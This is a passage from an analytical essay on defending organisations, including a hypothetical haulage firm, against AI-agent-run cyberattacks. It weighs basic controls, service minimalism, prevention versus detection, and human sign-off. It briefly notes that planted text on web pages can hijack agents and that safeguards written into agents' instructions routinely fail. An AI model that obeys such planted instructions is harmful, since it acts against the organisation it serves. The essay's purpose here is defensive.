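AI-specific defences are lacking partly because, in this kind of attack, companies can't add safeguards to the attacker's model. Separate guidance covers how to adopt agents safely.

Evidence also supports the ordinary measures. According to Martin, the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that the frameworks exploited, and judged that best practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) describes the flaws that the agents found as simple and well understood. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, citing the NCSC's annual review, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote services. The review covers attacks of every kind and ends in August 2026, before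 the autumn rise in AI-run attacks.

The advice hardly changed when the attacks did, which suggests that agencies may be repeating it out of habit. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* had recommended much the same steps to organisations in Northern Ireland before the autumn attacks, and Haigh acknowledges that none of his own recommendations is new. But agencies would also repeat old advice if attackers were still using old weaknesses.

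The agencies' conclusion that most attacks were preventable doesn't show how much protection the layers give together, because after almost any break-in an investigator can find a control that would have stopped it. A more useful test would compare breach rates at companies that followed the advice with those at similar companies that didn't, but none of the four agencies has published such a comparison. The attackers' failures are better evidence. The FortiGate attacker gave up on patched services, and Cairn's agents spent 16 hours on a database with sensible default settings and made no progress.

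So the advice seems well founded for the attacks of 2026. It is less certain to hold against models like those that compromised Zero Energy, though that network had no security team watching it.

### Fix the basics or buy AI tools first?

Sellers use "AI security" for two different kinds of product. One examines what a company's own AI agent reads and does, and can catch attacks that other layers miss. The other uses AI to search logs and respond to intruders, which makes an existing layer faster but doesn't necessarily cover a new kind of attack.

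The argument for buying AI-specific safeguards now is speed. John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. He also cited Elastic's finding that two-thirds of security centres lose a full day each week combining data from disconnected tools. In TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an executive at GitLab, which sells software development tools, argues that attackers now have the advantage and that purpose-built AI agents can outperform individual security researchers.

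I think a better argument for buying early is that no large organisation ever finishes the basics. Security firms have complained about default passwords for decades, and a company that waits to buy until it has removed them all will never buy.

An AI tool works from the company's own logs and list of machines, so if Harbeck doesn't know that an old test server exists, the tool probably won't monitor it.

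The NCSC expects AI defence to become the best answer eventually, and disagrees with vendors mainly about how soon. It has described a future where "red" agents search a company's systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents detect and contain breaches at machine speed, according to Futurescot. But David Chismon, its technology chief for architecture, warned that autonomous defence isn't mature enough to rely on, and that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that Harbeck's agent has to keep deliveries running, while an attacker's agent can crash a server and move on.

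For companies that run their own agents, basic security controls also come first. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that when the company's testers exploited an agent, they usually found the same ordinary failings: too many people could use the agent, its tools could run any code, its outbound traffic was unrestricted, and it could read secrets in plain text. Safeguards written into the agent's instructions routinely failed. NVIDIA offers a sandbox for agents, so these findings favour its products, but the finding about instructions agrees with the independent tests of such safeguards.

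SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article, also recommends limits outside the model, but describes the threat as still mostly theoretical, with no large, widely understood disaster so far. It cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious planted text on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. Harbeck should therefore restrict its invoicing agent's rights first, then add an AI-specific layer to address the harm that its remaining rights still permit.

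### Roth's case for removing services

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues for what he calls defensive minimalism, Help Net Security reports. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only uniform automated scans. An unusual in-house application at a small haulage company was fairly safe because no skilled attacker would bother with it. Agents can give such targets that attention with little effort, examining old interfaces, forgotten subdomains, code repository histories and even archived copies of a website.

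Roth doesn't think detection can make up for this, because an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline takes an hour. He wants companies to justify keeping every open port, plugin, feature, long-lived credential and supplier connection, and to withdraw some services entirely. He still wants basic controls such as phishing-resistant login, faster patching and offline backups.

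Having fewer services on the internet lowers the chance that an agent finds a way in. Suppose Harbeck has 40 such services, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that an agent can find and use. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. With ten services it is about 10%. Removing a service also removes flaws that no layer would recognise, which a fourth filter can't do.

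Security chiefs at a Cloud Security Alliance briefing in November reported that attackers got in through forgotten systems and systems inherited in acquisitions, the kinds Roth would remove. Fastly's summary of the briefing also puts retiring services first. This advice carries some weight because Fastly sells protection for services that stay online.

Minimalism is limited because some services have to stay. Harbeck's customers need the tracking website and its staff need email, so attackers can still use phishing and planted instructions. Removing a service that people use can also push them towards something less visible, such as a free file-sharing account. Minimalism probably works best on things nobody would miss, and Harbeck can't be sure which those are until it has a complete list.

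### Preventing attacks or detecting them?

The argument for prevention is that access limits, like those on the vendor organising engineering drawings, work before anyone detects an intruder. Eurasia Review suggests testing these limits with harmless records, including some outside a supplier's assignment, to check that the service refuses the forbidden records and that the supplier can still finish its work.

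The case for detection is that prevention depends on knowing what to refuse. Darktrace's *Security After Signatures* (2026) argues that attackers now exploit flaws before anyone discloses them and abuse trusted accounts, so defenders have to look for unusual behaviour. Darktrace sells this kind of detection. The NCSC does not sell it and agrees that today's frameworks are noisy, but Martin reports that it warns future ones may favour stealth.

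Repeated attempts make the two approaches depend on each other. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker cut off for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing access is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 0.1% and no detection, an attacker who can keep making independent attempts gets in eventually. If defenders catch just 1% of failed attempts, the chance of a break-in falls to about 9%, and if they catch 10%, to about 1%. Detection can be weak on any single attempt because a persistent attacker makes so many. But an attacker who returns under new addresses after being caught starts again each time, and five such campaigns would raise the 9% to about 38%. Prevention has to keep p low, or the attacker will get in before defenders have had enough chances to catch them.

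### Human sign-off or automatic response?

In the Cloud Security Alliance's draft briefing, the hardest gaps for defenders include approval chains that require human sign-off, response teams designed for one incident at a time, and purchasing processes that can't adopt a new defence within two to four weeks, according to Help Net Security. More than 800 security chiefs attended, and attackers using these frameworks had already breached some of their organisations, so these concerns are based partly on experience.

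The best argument for keeping a person in charge is that an automatic system can make mistakes as quickly as it makes correct decisions. Attackers can also provoke shutdowns or mislead an AI that reads the logs. Harmon proposes a "human in the lead" model, in which AI gathers evidence and carries out routine responses, people make the critical decisions, and the system documents each AI decision. Elastic could sell software for this model too, but it doesn't depend on Elastic's products.

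The advance authorisation that CISA recommends avoids some of the dispute, because managers make the hard decisions before an attack and name the people who may act on them. For a step as disruptive as disconnecting the customer database, Harbeck would still need one of those people to answer the phone at night, and it has only two people in security.
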